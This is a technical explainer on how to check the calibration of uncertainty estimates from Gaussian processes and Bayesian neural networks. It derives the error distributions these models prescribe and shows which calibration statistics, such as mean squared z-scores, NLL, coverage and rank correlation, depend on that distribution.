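# Bayesian neural networks and Gaussian processes as error models for calibration checks

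## Errors, uncertainties and the distribution that links them

A regression model predicts a number from a set of inputs, such as an alloy's melting point from its composition. Many such models return only that number, but Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks return a probability distribution over the possible values, and the width of that distribution measures the uncertainty. Engineers use the width to judge whether a part will stay within tolerance, and researchers use it to choose the next experiment. Wrong widths can lead to bad decisions, so a careful user compares them with the model's errors on held-out data, which played no part in training. This comparison requires knowing how the errors should be distributed if the widths are right.

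For each prediction, let the error E be the observed value minus the predicted one, and let the uncertainty u be the standard deviation that the model reports. A simple relation connects them:

E = u × e

A prediction's error equals u × e in this model, where u is the prediction's uncertainty and e is a random number from a distribution D with mean zero and variance one. Pernot (2023) derives the common validation methods from this relation in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*. The relation assumes that errors average out to zero and that u is their standard deviation, but it leaves the shape of D open. If the observed values also have measurement errors, u has to include them, so Pernot adds the prediction and measurement variances and takes the square root.

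Dividing an error by its uncertainty recovers e. The ratio z = E/u is the z-score, and if the uncertainties are right, a collection of z-scores is a sample from D. (Physicists often use the same word for something else. Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026), in *VERaiPHY*, a guide to statistical standards for machine learning in physics, define a z-score as a p-value converted to a number of standard deviations.)

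### Why a correct u fixes the spread and not the shape

The table holds five invented temperature predictions, each with its u, and two invented sets of observations to compare them with.

| Prediction | u | Observed, set 1 | E | z | Observed, set 2 | E | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 19 | −1 | −0.5 | 19 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 35 | 4 | 41 | 6 | 1.5 | 33 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 52 | 2 | 2 |
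| 64 | 2 | 61 | −3 | −1.5 | 63 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 80 | 6 | 83 | 3 | 0.5 | 77 | −3 | −0.5 |

In set 2 the largest error is −3 degrees, on the last prediction, but it is unremarkable because u there is 6. The surprising error is the 2 degrees on the third prediction, where u is only 1. This difference is visible in the z-scores, which are −0.5 and 2, but not in the raw errors.

In both sets the z-scores average exactly zero and their squares average exactly one, so the uncertainties are perfect if judged by spread alone. But the z-scores are spread evenly in set 1, while set 2 has four small ones and an outlier. As a result, three of the five errors in set 1 are smaller than their u, compared with four of five in set 2. Five points prove nothing about a real model, but it is true in general that infinitely many distributions with different shapes have a variance of one.

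The usual alternative to the normal distribution is the Student-t, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails. With few degrees of freedom it produces many extreme values, and as the degrees of freedom increase it approaches the normal. For a Student-t with four degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance one, about 77% of errors fall within one u of the prediction, against 68% for a normal D, and about 1.3% fall beyond 3u, against 0.27%. Both distributions place about 95% of errors within 1.96u.

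Pernot's primer shows the same contrast on a larger scale, with synthetic datasets of 5,000 points. One has normal errors and another has Student-t errors with four degrees of freedom, both with the correct u. The variance of the z-scores was 1.02 for the first and 0.96 for the second, and both sets passed. When Pernot doubled every u in the normal set, the variance fell to 0.26 and the set failed. Another variant shuffled the u values among the predictions. The variance of the errors still matched the mean squared uncertainty (a ratio of 0.98), but the variance of the z-scores rose to 53.8 because the shuffle paired large errors with tiny uncertainties. Z-scores therefore test each error against its own u, which a comparison of overall averages does not do.

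### Calibration, sharpness, coverage and PIT values

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define calibration as the statistical consistency between predictive distributions and the observations that follow. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, so it depends only on the predictions. They recommend looking for the sharpest predictions among the calibrated ones.

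When a model supplies only u, the definition weakens to average calibration, which requires the z-scores to have variance one over the test set. This is a weak test of any individual uncertainty. In another of Pernot's synthetic sets, the uncertainties scatter around a constant and are unrelated to the likely size of each error, yet the z-scores have variance 1.02.

Coverage is the share of observations that fall inside the model's intervals. About 95% of observations should fall inside the model's 95% intervals. A full predictive distribution gives each interval directly, as the range between its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. With u alone, the modeller has to choose a multiple of u, and the right multiple depends on D. Coverage also has to be measured on held-out data. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, point out that a Gaussian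 process fitted to noise-free observations passes through every training point with an interval of zero width, so coverage on the training data is 100% at every level.

The PIT value (probability integral transform) of an observation is the probability that the predictive distribution assigns to values at or below it. For a normal predictive distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation u = 1, an observation of 50 has a PIT value of 0.5, and an observation of 52 has one of about 0.98. If the predictive distributions are right, PIT values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. A U-shaped histogram, with too many values near 0 and 1, means the distributions are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide.

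A flat PIT histogram is necessary but not sufficient for predictive distributions to be correct. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 occasions, each time drawing a mean from a standard normal distribution and then an observation from a normal distribution with that mean and variance one. A forecaster who knows the mean each time gets a flat histogram, but so does one who ignores it and always issues a normal distribution with mean zero and variance two. Both are calibrated in the PIT sense, and only sharpness shows that the second is much less useful. Gneiting and colleagues also describe an example from Hamill, in which a forecaster assigns each task at random to one of three students, whose forecasts are respectively too high, too low and too wide. The histogram looks flat to the eye even though every forecast is wrong.

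### Two kinds of model with a full predictive distribution

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, define it by how the function's values at different inputs vary together. For any finite list of inputs, the values there jointly follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution. Before seeing any data, the user picks a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two inputs correlate, which determines whether typical functions are smooth or jagged and how fast they vary. Fitting the training data is like drawing many functions and discarding those that disagree with the data, but the calculation doesn't require sampling. Because all the values are jointly normal, fixing some of them leaves the others normal, with a mean and variance given by a formula. The model therefore gives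 a full predictive distribution at every new input without further assumptions. With normal measurement noise, this distribution stays normal, so D is the standard normal distribution.

However, the normal distribution that a Gaussian process predicts depends on its kernel. Graziani and Ngom (2025), in *Kernel Model Validation*, stress that different kernels can produce quite different uncertainties from the same data. They also object to the common habit of declaring a Gaussian process valid because its mean-squared error on held-out data is small, since this leaves the uncertainties untested.

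A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, whereas an ordinary network has one fixed value for each. The user supplies a prior (the distribution over weights before any data) and a likelihood, or noise model, which is the distribution of an observation given the weights. Bayes' rule combines these with the training data to give the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data. The predictive distribution is the average of the network's output distributions over all possible weights, in proportion to their posterior probability. It includes both the noise in the data and the uncertainty about the weights.

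Nobody can compute that average exactly for a network of useful size. Like many practitioners, Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Likelihood Distributions*, replace the posterior with a simpler approximation and draw weights from it repeatedly. They use independent normal distributions for the weights and draw 100 times per prediction at the validation stage. More draws give a better approximation but take more computation, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

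The resulting distribution need not be normal, even if every component is. Each draw of weights contributes a normal distribution with its own centre, and a mixture of these can have heavy tails, skew or two peaks. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) shows that the exact distribution is a mixture of normal distributions in the special case where the inner weights can take only a finite number of values. The shape also depends on the choice of noise model. Hsia and colleagues compare the customary normal model with skewed and heavy-tailed alternatives, each of which changes the predictive distribution. So for a Bayesian neural network D has a definite shape, but that shape may differ from one input to the next, and software that passes on only a mean and a standard deviation does not preserve it.

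### Methods that supply only a number

Many popular methods give an uncertainty u without specifying the shape of the error distribution. In the bootstrap, one trains many copies of a model, each on a random resample of the training data, and takes the standard deviation of their predictions as u. Palmer, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrated bootstrap for uncertainty quantification in regression models*, found that u was too large for random forests (ensembles of decision trees) on the three datasets they show first, and too small for an ensemble of 200 Gaussian processes. They replaced u by a × u + b, with a and b chosen to fit errors from cross-validation, and the new values were much better. (People also call this adjustment "calibration", which can be confused with the property of the same name.) The label "Gaussian process" can mislead here, because the ensemble's u is the spread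 between its members' predictions and does not use the normal distribution that each member supplies.

Scaling or shifting u can correct the spread of the errors, but it does not reveal the shape of their distribution. Palmer and colleagues write that the ratios of error to uncertainty should be normally distributed if the model is unbiased and its uncertainties are accurate. This is an assumption that does not follow from E = u × e. Pernot's Student-t set is a counterexample, because its u is correct but its ratios are not normally distributed.

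Pernot (2024), in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, examined random-forest predictions for 33 datasets of materials properties, with uncertainties that had all been rescaled by a polynomial after training. Student-t distributions fitted the z-scores well in nearly every set, but the best-fitting degrees of freedom ranged from 1, which is extremely heavy-tailed, to 1,743, which is practically normal. Pernot says these fits are only indicative, but the range is too wide to justify a default shape. As a result, all 33 sets had more coverage within one u than the 67% that a normal D would give. At 1.96u, coverage was acceptable for 18 of the 23 sets that Pernot considered testable.

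### The claim about prescribed distributions

Some checks can't be interpreted without D. For example, the correlation between the size of the errors and u should be positive, but how large it should be depends on D. To estimate the expected value, a validator can keep the model's actual uncertainties, draw artificial errors from an assumed D, compute the statistic, and repeat this thousands of times. The average is a simulated reference value for a calibrated model, and it will be wrong if the assumed D is wrong.

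In *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, Pernot (2024) studied nine published datasets and concluded that D, the distribution linking errors to uncertainties, is not necessarily normal and that one usually cannot know it in advance. Pernot makes an exception for Bayesian neural networks and Gaussian processes, describing D as prescribed in those cases, and then advises readers to test whether a hypothetical D suits their dataset before simulating from it.

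This exception would let the user of a Gaussian process apply checks that are unavailable to the user of a random forest. Its usefulness depends on which error distribution D the model implies, whether the errors follow D, and whether the check requires D at all. The first can be derived mathematically before any test data arrive, but the second can only be settled with held-out data. Pion and Vazquez report that the intervals of Gaussian processes are often too narrow or too wide in practice, although each of those models had a normal D. A check based on the mean of the squared z-scores does not require D, because its target is 1 whatever the distribution's shape.

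A model's uncertainties can have the right size even when it assumes the wrong distribution D for its errors. For example, a Gaussian process with uncertainties of the right size may prescribe a normal D while its actual errors have heavy tails. A check on the mean squared z-score would rightly pass this model. But a simulated reference for the correlation would be wrong, because it is built on the normal D, and the model might fail that check.

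## Working out what the model says about its errors

A validator should write down the prescribed error distribution before looking at any held-out errors, because a distribution chosen afterwards can be made to fit almost anything. A Gaussian process usually has a formula for this distribution, though it is possible to use the wrong version of it. A Bayesian neural network has samples instead of a formula, and the validator should keep them.

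### The Gaussian process formula

A prediction at a new input x₀ uses three sets of kernel values. K is the matrix of values between every pair of training inputs, k₀ is the list of values between x₀ and each training input, and k(x₀, x₀) is the variance of the function at x₀ before any data. Let y be the training observations, σ² the noise variance and I the identity matrix. If the process has mean zero before the data, *Regression* gives

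mean = k₀ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x₀, x₀) − k₀ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k₀

The mean is a weighted sum of the training observations. The variance is the prior variance minus an amount that depends on how strongly the function at x₀ correlates with the function at the training inputs.

With a single training point, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.25, the one observation is 2, and the kernel value between its input and x₀ is 0.8. The predicted mean at x₀ is 0.8 × 2 / 1.25 = 1.28, and the variance is 1 − 0.8² / 1.25 = 0.488, so the standard deviation is 0.70.

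The observed values affect the predictive mean but not the predictive variance. If the observation had been 20, which this process would almost never produce, the standard deviation would still be 0.70. So a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel does not widen its predictions when the training data are more extreme than the kernel implies. Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, call this a "somewhat disappointing feature".

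### Function value or observation

The variance of 0.488 is for the function value at x₀. A held-out observation also has noise, so its predictive variance is 0.488 + 0.25 = 0.738, which makes u equal to 0.86. People often forget to add the noise variance σ², partly because standard code leaves it to them. The algorithm printed in *Regression*, for example, returns the variance for noise-free test data. Graziani and Ngom also write their predictive equation for the function values, so anyone who applies it to noisy test data must add the noise variances first.

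In the example, a validator who divides by the standard deviation of the function, 0.70, instead of that of the observation, 0.86, would find a mean squared z-score of about 1.51, and the 95% intervals would cover 89% of observations. More data make the mistake worse. After 25 observations at x₀, the variance of the function falls to 0.0099 while the noise variance stays at 0.25, so the mean squared z-score would be about 26 and the model would look very overconfident even though it is exactly right.

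If the reference values come from a deterministic simulation, they have no noise, so the function value is the correct target and adding σ² makes u too large. A fitted σ² normally includes the measurement error already, so adding the instrument's stated variance counts that error twice.

Software can make it unclear which number is the noise variance. *Gaussian Process Regression*, a chapter of Gramacy's textbook *Surrogates*, writes the covariance of the observations as τ²(C + gI), where C holds correlations, τ² is an overall scale and g is a parameter called the nugget. The noise variance is τ² × g. With τ² = 25 and g = 0.01 it is 0.25, so a user who mistakes the nugget for the noise variance gets a value 25 times too small. Code may also add a tiny constant, the jitter, to the diagonal of the matrix to keep the arithmetic stable. The jitter is about 0.00000001 in the chapter's examples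 and does not represent measurement error.

### One error or many errors together

For a set of test inputs, the same formula gives covariances as well as variances. Errors at neighbouring inputs tend to be positively correlated, because a smooth function that lies above its predicted mean at one input probably lies above it nearby too.

Suppose the function has u = 1 at two test inputs and the two errors have a correlation of 0.95. Errors of 1 and −1 are each unremarkable, but the difference between the errors has variance 2 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.1, or a standard deviation of 0.32, so a gap of 2 is more than six standard deviations. Errors of 2 and 2 are less surprising than they would be if the errors were independent, because an error of 2 at one input makes a similar error likely at the other. Independent noise weakens the correlation. With a noise variance of 0.25 at both inputs, the correlation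 between the errors of the observations falls from 0.95 to 0.76.

The single-point distributions describe each error separately, but how much a statistic computed over a whole test set should vary depends on the joint distribution. Graziani and Ngom rotate the vector of errors onto the principal axes of its covariance matrix and divide each rotated error by the standard deviation along its axis. If the model is right, the results are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For a Gaussian process, the relation E = u × e holds for both the original and the rotated errors, but the values of e are independent only for the rotated ones.

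### Hyperparameters, known or estimated

All of this treats the hyperparameters as known. In practice people estimate them, usually by choosing the values that make the training data most probable, and insert the estimates into the formula. This plug-in prediction is a normal distribution, but it leaves out the uncertainty about the estimates.

There is an exact correction for estimating one hyperparameter, the overall scale τ². Gramacy's chapter uses the estimate τ̂² = yᵀC⁻¹y / n, where n is the number of training points. Using this estimate in place of the true value turns the normal distribution into a Student-t with n degrees of freedom. One example in the chapter has eight training points on a sine wave with amplitude 5, so a 95% interval needs a multiple of 2.31, and the usual 1.96 covers only 91.4%. With 100 training points, 1.96 covers 94.7%, and few people would correct for the difference.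 The rest of the chapter uses the normal distribution, and Gramacy acknowledges dropping the word "approximation" from the description.

Shah and colleagues treat the general case, the Student-t process. They give the scale a prior distribution with v degrees of freedom, average over it, and obtain a Student-t prediction with v + n degrees of freedom. The mean is the same as for a Gaussian process with the same kernel. The variance is multiplied by

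(v + β − 2) / (v + n − 2)

where β = yᵀK⁻¹y measures how large the training observations are compared with what the kernel allows. Its expected value is n. If v is 5 and 100 training points give β = 200, the factor is 1.97, and every u grows by about 40%. So this model does respond to surprising data. *From Target Tracking to Targeting Track* (2025), which uses Student-t processes to follow moving objects, has the same rule for the degrees of freedom.

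A Student-t process doesn't solve the problem of heavy-tailed errors when the training set is large. Its heavy tails come from not knowing a single scale shared by all the function values, and a large training set determines that scale almost completely. Shah and colleagues prove that its prediction tends to the Gaussian process prediction as n grows. With v = 5 and n = 100, the prescribed distribution has 105 degrees of freedom, and its kurtosis (the average fourth power of the z-scores, a measure of how heavy the tails are) is 3.06, against 3 for a normal. The errors in the nine datasets that Pernot studied had heavier tails, with best-fitting degrees of freedom between 1.4 and 20.

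A more elaborate prior doesn't help either. Shah and colleagues also tried a prior on the entire covariance function instead of a single scale, and got the same Student-t process.

The remaining hyperparameters have no such closed form, and they can matter more than the scale. *Regression* fits data from a process with noise standard deviation 0.1 and length-scale 1, where the length-scale is roughly how far one must move before the function changes much. Fixing the length-scale at 0.3 and refitting the rest gives a noise standard deviation of 0.00005, because the flexible function passes through nearly every point. Fixing it at 3 gives 0.89, because the function is too stiff to follow the data and most of the variation is treated as noise. A user who is unsure between such values can draw many sets of hyperparameters from their posterior and average the resulting predictive distributions.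 The average of these normal distributions at x₀ is generally not normal.

### Noise that isn't normal

The formulas also require normal noise. If the user instead gives each observation independent Student-t noise, so that the model can tolerate outliers, the posterior over functions no longer has an exact formula. Software generally approximates it, often with a normal distribution. The predictive distribution for an observation is then the distribution of a roughly normal function value plus Student-t noise.

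The shape of this sum depends on the relative sizes of its parts. Suppose the noise has six degrees of freedom and a variance of 0.5. Far from the training data, where the function's variance might also be 0.5, the kurtosis of the sum is 3.75. Close to the data, where the function's variance might be 0.05, it is 5.48. The model therefore has no single D, and the tails are heaviest where it has the most data.

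Transformations change D as well. Many people fit a Gaussian process to the logarithm of a positive quantity such as a concentration. The errors are normal on the log scale but skewed after converting back. With a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, the skewness is 1.75, compared with 0 for a symmetric distribution. The simplest solution is to validate on the scale where the model's errors are normal.

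### Averaging a network over its weights

In symbols, a Bayesian neural network's average over its weights w is

p(y | x₀, data) = ∫ p(y | x₀, w) p(w | data) dw

Here p(w | data) is the posterior and p(y | x₀, w) is the noise model. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, a position paper on Bayesian deep learning, approximate it in the standard way, with S draws of the weights:

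p(y | x₀, data) ≈ (1/S) × [p(y | x₀, w₁) + … + p(y | x₀, w_S)]

With normal noise, draw s has mean μₛ and variance σₛ², and the prediction is an equal mixture of S normals. To sample from the mixture, one picks a draw at random and samples from its normal. Averaging the S outputs instead would give a single normal that is far too narrow.

Pernot lists "normal likelihood models" among the methods that specify the error distribution, which is true of a network with one set of weights. When the prediction averages over sets of weights, it is a mixture, and the noise model specifies only the distribution of each component.

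The mean and variance of the mixture are easy to work out. For draw s, the average of y² is σₛ² + μₛ². Averaging this over the draws and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the total variance:

u² = (average of the σₛ²) + (variance of the μₛ)

This is the law of total variance. The average of the σₛ² is the noise part, often called aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data will not reduce it. The variance of the μₛ, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from uncertainty about the weights. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) explains that this part can shrink with more data. The paper studies networks with an extra random variable among their inputs, where even a single draw of the weights can give a distribution that isn't normal.

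*Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) derives the same formula. Its experiments use the same noise variance for all inputs, so any change in u between inputs comes from the weights alone.

It is also possible to leave out the noise by mistake with a Bayesian neural network. In the usual kind, the spread of the outputs over repeated draws reflects only uncertainty in the weights, as *A Framework for Variational Inference of Lightweight Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) points out, so the network has to predict the noise variance as a separate output. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) fitted networks to 20 points from a cubic curve with noise of standard deviation 3, and found that using only the spread between networks gave worse uncertainties than having each network learn a variance.

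But some networks deliberately break this convention, and adding a noise term to them would be an error. The *Lightweight* paper trains the weight distributions so that the spread of the outputs already contains the noise. Hsia and colleagues similarly set the centre and width of their noise model from the mean and standard deviation of the repeated outputs. In their Student-t version, which has five degrees of freedom, D is the same unit-variance Student-t at every input. You can tell which convention a network follows from its training loss, which shows what the model compares with the observations.

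### Two mixtures that u cannot tell apart from a normal

The variance does not capture the shape of the error distribution. Suppose that at one input, two draws of the weights give the same mean but different noise variances, N(0, 1) and N(0, 9), where the numbers in brackets are the mean and the variance. The total variance is the average noise variance plus the variance of the means, 5 + 0 = 5, so u = 2.24. The average fourth power of the error is (3 × 1 + 3 × 81) / 2 = 123, and dividing by 5² gives a kurtosis of 4.92, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

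At another input the draws have the same noise variance but different means, giving N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1). The total variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so u = 1.41. The average fourth power is 10, and the kurtosis is 10 / 4 = 2.5, so the tails are lighter than a normal's.

| | Normal | N(0, 1) and N(0, 9) | N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | 3 | 4.92 | 2.5 |
| Share within 1u | 68.3% | 75.9% | 65.3% |
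| Share within 1.96u | 95.0% | 92.8% | 96.2% |
| Share beyond 3u | 0.27% | 1.27% | 0.06% |
| Multiple of u for a 95% interval | 1.96 | 2.21 | 1.87 |

If a validator builds "95%" intervals as the mean ± 1.96u, they will contain 92.8% of observations that follow the N(0, 1) and N(0, 9) mixture exactly. With a large test set, a coverage check would reject this model, although every probability it gives is correct. The shares of observations within 1u and beyond 3u are almost the same as for a Student-t with four degrees of freedom, although neither component of the mixture has heavy tails.

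Larger differences between the predicted means can give the combined distribution two peaks. An equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1) has mean 0, but only 2.3% of its probability lies within 1 of that mean, compared with 25% for a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

Both mixtures could come from the same network at different inputs. Pernot, writing about methods where D is unknown, assumes one shape for the whole dataset to avoid unlimited complexity, and acknowledges that there is no evidence for this. For a Bayesian neural network, the assumption is unnecessary, because the samples give the shape at each input, and it is usually false. Even with constant noise, the predictive distribution is close to normal where the draws nearly agree and takes on the shape of the draws' distribution elsewhere.

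### What each inference method returns

Whether D is normal depends heavily on how the software approximates the posterior. The table assumes normal noise, and the definitions follow *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) and Sommer and Rügamer.

| Method | How it represents the posterior | Predictive distribution |
|---|---|---|
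| Linearised Laplace | A normal distribution around one trained set of weights, with a straight-line approximation to the network | Normal |
| Mean-field variational inference | A separate normal distribution for each weight, fitted to be close to the posterior | Mixture, one component per draw |
| Deep ensemble | Several networks, trained independently from different random starting weights | Mixture, one component per network |
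| Particle methods | Several networks, trained together with a force that pushes them apart | Mixture, one component per network |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | A long random walk through weight settings that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability | Mixture, one component per stored draw |

The linearised Laplace method gives a normal distribution for the network's output because it approximates the network as a linear function of its weights, and a linear function of normally distributed weights is normal. Adding independent normal noise with a fixed variance keeps the distribution normal. Mean-field variational inference also uses normal distributions for the weights, but it passes the weights through the nonlinear network itself, so the output distribution can have almost any shape. The same is true when weights are drawn from a Laplace approximation without linearising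 the network.

Markov chain Monte Carlo makes the fewest assumptions about the posterior's shape. Sommer and Rügamer describe neural network posteriors as highly multimodal, with many separate regions of high probability. Networks drawn from different regions can represent different functions, and where these disagree, the predictive distribution may have several peaks. Deep ensembles also collect networks from different regions, although Sommer and Rügamer note that an ensemble is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

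For ensembles, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks and define the prediction as an equally weighted mixture of five normals, but they then replace the mixture with a single normal that has the same mean and variance, "for ease of computing quantiles and predictive probabilities". Others do the same, including *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024), which also uses five networks. *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (2025) calls the combined prediction a Gaussian mixture but writes it as a single normal.

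So an ensemble can have two candidate distributions, and the one to validate is the one users receive. D is the single normal if the software computes its intervals from that, and the mixture if the intervals come from the mixture's quantiles. In the first case, the mixture only shows how much error the normal approximation introduces. The intervals and the reference should come from the same distribution.

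The same principle applies to the temperature T, which many users adjust. Raising the posterior to the power 1/T with T below 1 narrows it, and networks often predict better as a result. Cheng and colleagues tried values from 1 down to 0.0000001. A lower temperature generally brings the draws closer together and reduces the part of u² that comes from the weights. The prescribed distribution is the one at the temperature used, even though Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1.

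### Simulate from the samples

For most Bayesian neural networks, then, the way to simulate errors is to use the stored predictive samples and not the mean and u. For every test input, the validator keeps μₛ and σₛ² for each draw of the weights. One simulated test set takes three steps:

1. Pick one draw s at random.
2. At every test input, sample an observation from the normal distribution with mean μₛ and variance σₛ² at that input.
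3. Subtract the overall predictive mean at each input to get the simulated errors, and divide by u where a statistic needs z-scores.

Simulating the test-set errors from the model about 10,000 times, the number Pernot uses, gives the distribution any statistic should have if the model is right. Using the same draw s for the whole test set in each simulation preserves the correlations between errors, since weights that give too high a value at one input often do so at similar inputs. A new draw for each input would keep the distribution at each point correct but lose those correlations. An ensemble of five contains only five functions, so its joint distribution is crude either way.

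Keeping the mean and variance of each draw is better than keeping random outputs. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, compared ways to reconstruct a predictive distribution from such samples. In simulations repeated 1,000 times, where the true distribution was a Student-t with 14 degrees of freedom, a mixture built from the means and variances of 50 draws came closer to the truth, as measured by the logarithmic score, than a smoothed histogram of 20,000 random outputs. They also show that a normal distribution with the sample mean and standard deviation does not converge to the truth, however many draws it uses, unless the true predictive distribution is normal. It does converge under a score that depends only on the mean and variance, so the problem can go unnoticed.

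Storage is rarely an obstacle. A test set of 5,000 inputs with 1,000 draws needs ten million numbers, or about 80 megabytes, and the weights don't need to be moved.

For a Gaussian process with normal noise and plug-in hyperparameters, the mean and u determine the predictive distribution at each point exactly, and the covariance matrix is also needed for the joint distribution across points. A Student-t process also requires its degrees of freedom. If a network's predictive samples were not kept, the validator can run the saved weights on the test inputs again. If the weights are gone too, the validator knows no more about the error distribution than they would with a random forest.

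## Which calibration statistics depend on the error distribution

For a calibrated model, the relation E = u × e implies that e averages zero and e² averages one, whatever the shape of D. A statistic whose expected value follows from those two averages therefore has the same reference value for every D. The reference values of statistics built on absolute errors, ranks or the share of errors inside an interval change with the shape of D.

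The errors of two perfectly calibrated models can have different kurtosis. It is 3 for normal errors and 6 for Student-t errors with six degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance one.

### Mean squared z-scores and the negative log-likelihood

The simplest statistic is the mean of the squared z-scores:

ZMS = average of (E/u)²

The mean of the squared z-scores (ZMS) has a reference value of 1 for both models. Pernot prefers it to the variance of the z-scores, since a small group of errors rarely averages exactly zero even when the whole set does. But the ZMS can be close to 1 even when the predictions are biased. In one of Pernot's nine datasets, 5,000 predictions of molecules' solubility in oil relative to water, the z-scores had mean −0.26 and variance 0.90. The ZMS, which is the variance plus the squared mean, was 0.90 + 0.07 = 0.97, close to 1 only because the bias made up for uncertainties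 that were slightly too large. So the validator should also check the mean.

D affects how much the ZMS varies around 1 by chance. With M independent test points, the standard error of the ZMS is √((κ − 1)/M), where κ is the kurtosis of D. For 2,000 points, that is 0.032 under the normal and 0.050 under the Student-t. A ZMS of 1.08 is therefore 2.5 standard errors above 1 under the normal and 1.6 under the Student-t.

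The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of the predicted density at the observed values. With a normal density it becomes

NLL = ½ × (ZMS + average of ln u² + ln 2π)

A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) is better, but its value depends on the units of the data and the size of the uncertainties, so it means little alone. Replacing the mean squared z-score (ZMS) with 1 in the NLL formula gives a reference value. Pernot points out that this needs no simulation, and that comparing the NLL with the reference amounts to checking whether the ZMS is 1.

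Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) instead obtained the reference by simulation in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, a comparison of metrics on chemical data. For a random forest trained on 100 molecules, the NLL was 1.73 and the reference 1.46. By the formula, this gap of 0.27 corresponds to a ZMS of 1 + 2 × 0.27 = 1.54, so the uncertainties were about 20% too small. With 150,000 training molecules, the NLL was 1.11 and the reference 1.09. The NLL fell by 0.62 between these models and the reference by 0.37, so more than half of the improvement came from smaller uncertainties rather than better calibration.

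Using the NLL without its reference can leave a clear error in u undetected. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, generated perfectly calibrated predictions and then multiplied every u by 0.9. The NLL generally did not reveal the change. This is because the ZMS rises to 1.23, which adds 0.117 to the NLL, but the logarithm of the smaller u subtracts 0.105, so the NLL rises by only 0.012. The gap between the NLL and its reference for the new uncertainties is the full 0.117.

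This reference holds only for the normal formula. If a network uses a Student-t noise model, the expected value of its log-likelihood depends on D. With u = 1 and the Student-t density with six degrees of freedom, the average is 1.39 if the errors follow that density and 1.44 if they are normal, while the normal formula gives 1.42 in both cases.

### Coverage and calibration curves

Suppose a validator has only a mean and a u, and builds the intervals with the normal multiples of u, but the errors actually follow the Student-t:

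| Nominal coverage | Multiple of u (normal) | Actual coverage, Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 56.0% |
| 80% | 1.28 | 83.2% |
| 90% | 1.64 | 90.9% |
| 95% | 1.96 | 94.7% |

The 50% interval's coverage is six percentage points too high even though every u is correct. With 2,000 test points, the standard error of that coverage is 1.1 percentage points, so the check would reject the model. The 95% interval would pass, so that level is the least informative about shape and the safest for a validator who doesn't know D.

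A calibration curve plots actual against nominal coverage at every level, and the miscalibration area is the area between this curve and the diagonal. For the calibrated model with Student-t errors, the area is about 0.036 when the nominal levels are computed from a normal distribution. Rasmussen and colleagues flagged two of their nine random forests as miscalibrated from areas of similar size, 0.03 and 0.05. The variance of the z-scores confirmed the problem for both forests, which the area alone could not have done. In the same study, a neural network for ionisation energies passed with a z-score variance of 1.03, despite an area of 0.07. Its z-scores were clearly not normal.

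A small miscalibration area does not guarantee that the uncertainties are calibrated either. Rasmussen and colleagues took errors whose spread matched their uncertainties, then enlarged those with small uncertainties by 25% and shrank those with large uncertainties by 20%. Each half had an area of 0.07, but the area for the full set was close to zero because the deviations cancelled.

A model with a full predictive distribution supplies its own intervals, so we can use the diagonal as the correct reference without guessing the error distribution. If the curve departs from the diagonal, u or the shape of the predictive distribution may be wrong, and the curve doesn't show which.

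### Rank correlation and the simulated reference

Large errors should tend to occur where u is large. People often measure this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is the correlation between the ranks of the absolute errors and the ranks of u. The correlation cannot reach 1 because errors can also be small where u is large. Rasmussen and colleagues drew errors from normal distributions with known standard deviations, the ideal case, and got a correlation of 0.55 over a wide range of standard deviations. Over the range from 0.5 to 1.5, which is closer to what they see in chemical data, it was 0.31.

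Without a reference value, researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar correlations. Rasmussen and colleagues cite one group that took correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 as a sign that the uncertainties were useful, and another that took 0.52 as a reason not to trust the ranking. They propose simulating a reference value with a normal D, typically using 1,000 repetitions. For the nine random forests, the reference values were between 0.18 and 0.21 and the observed correlations were between 0.10 and 0.14, so the uncertainties ranked the errors less well than they should have.

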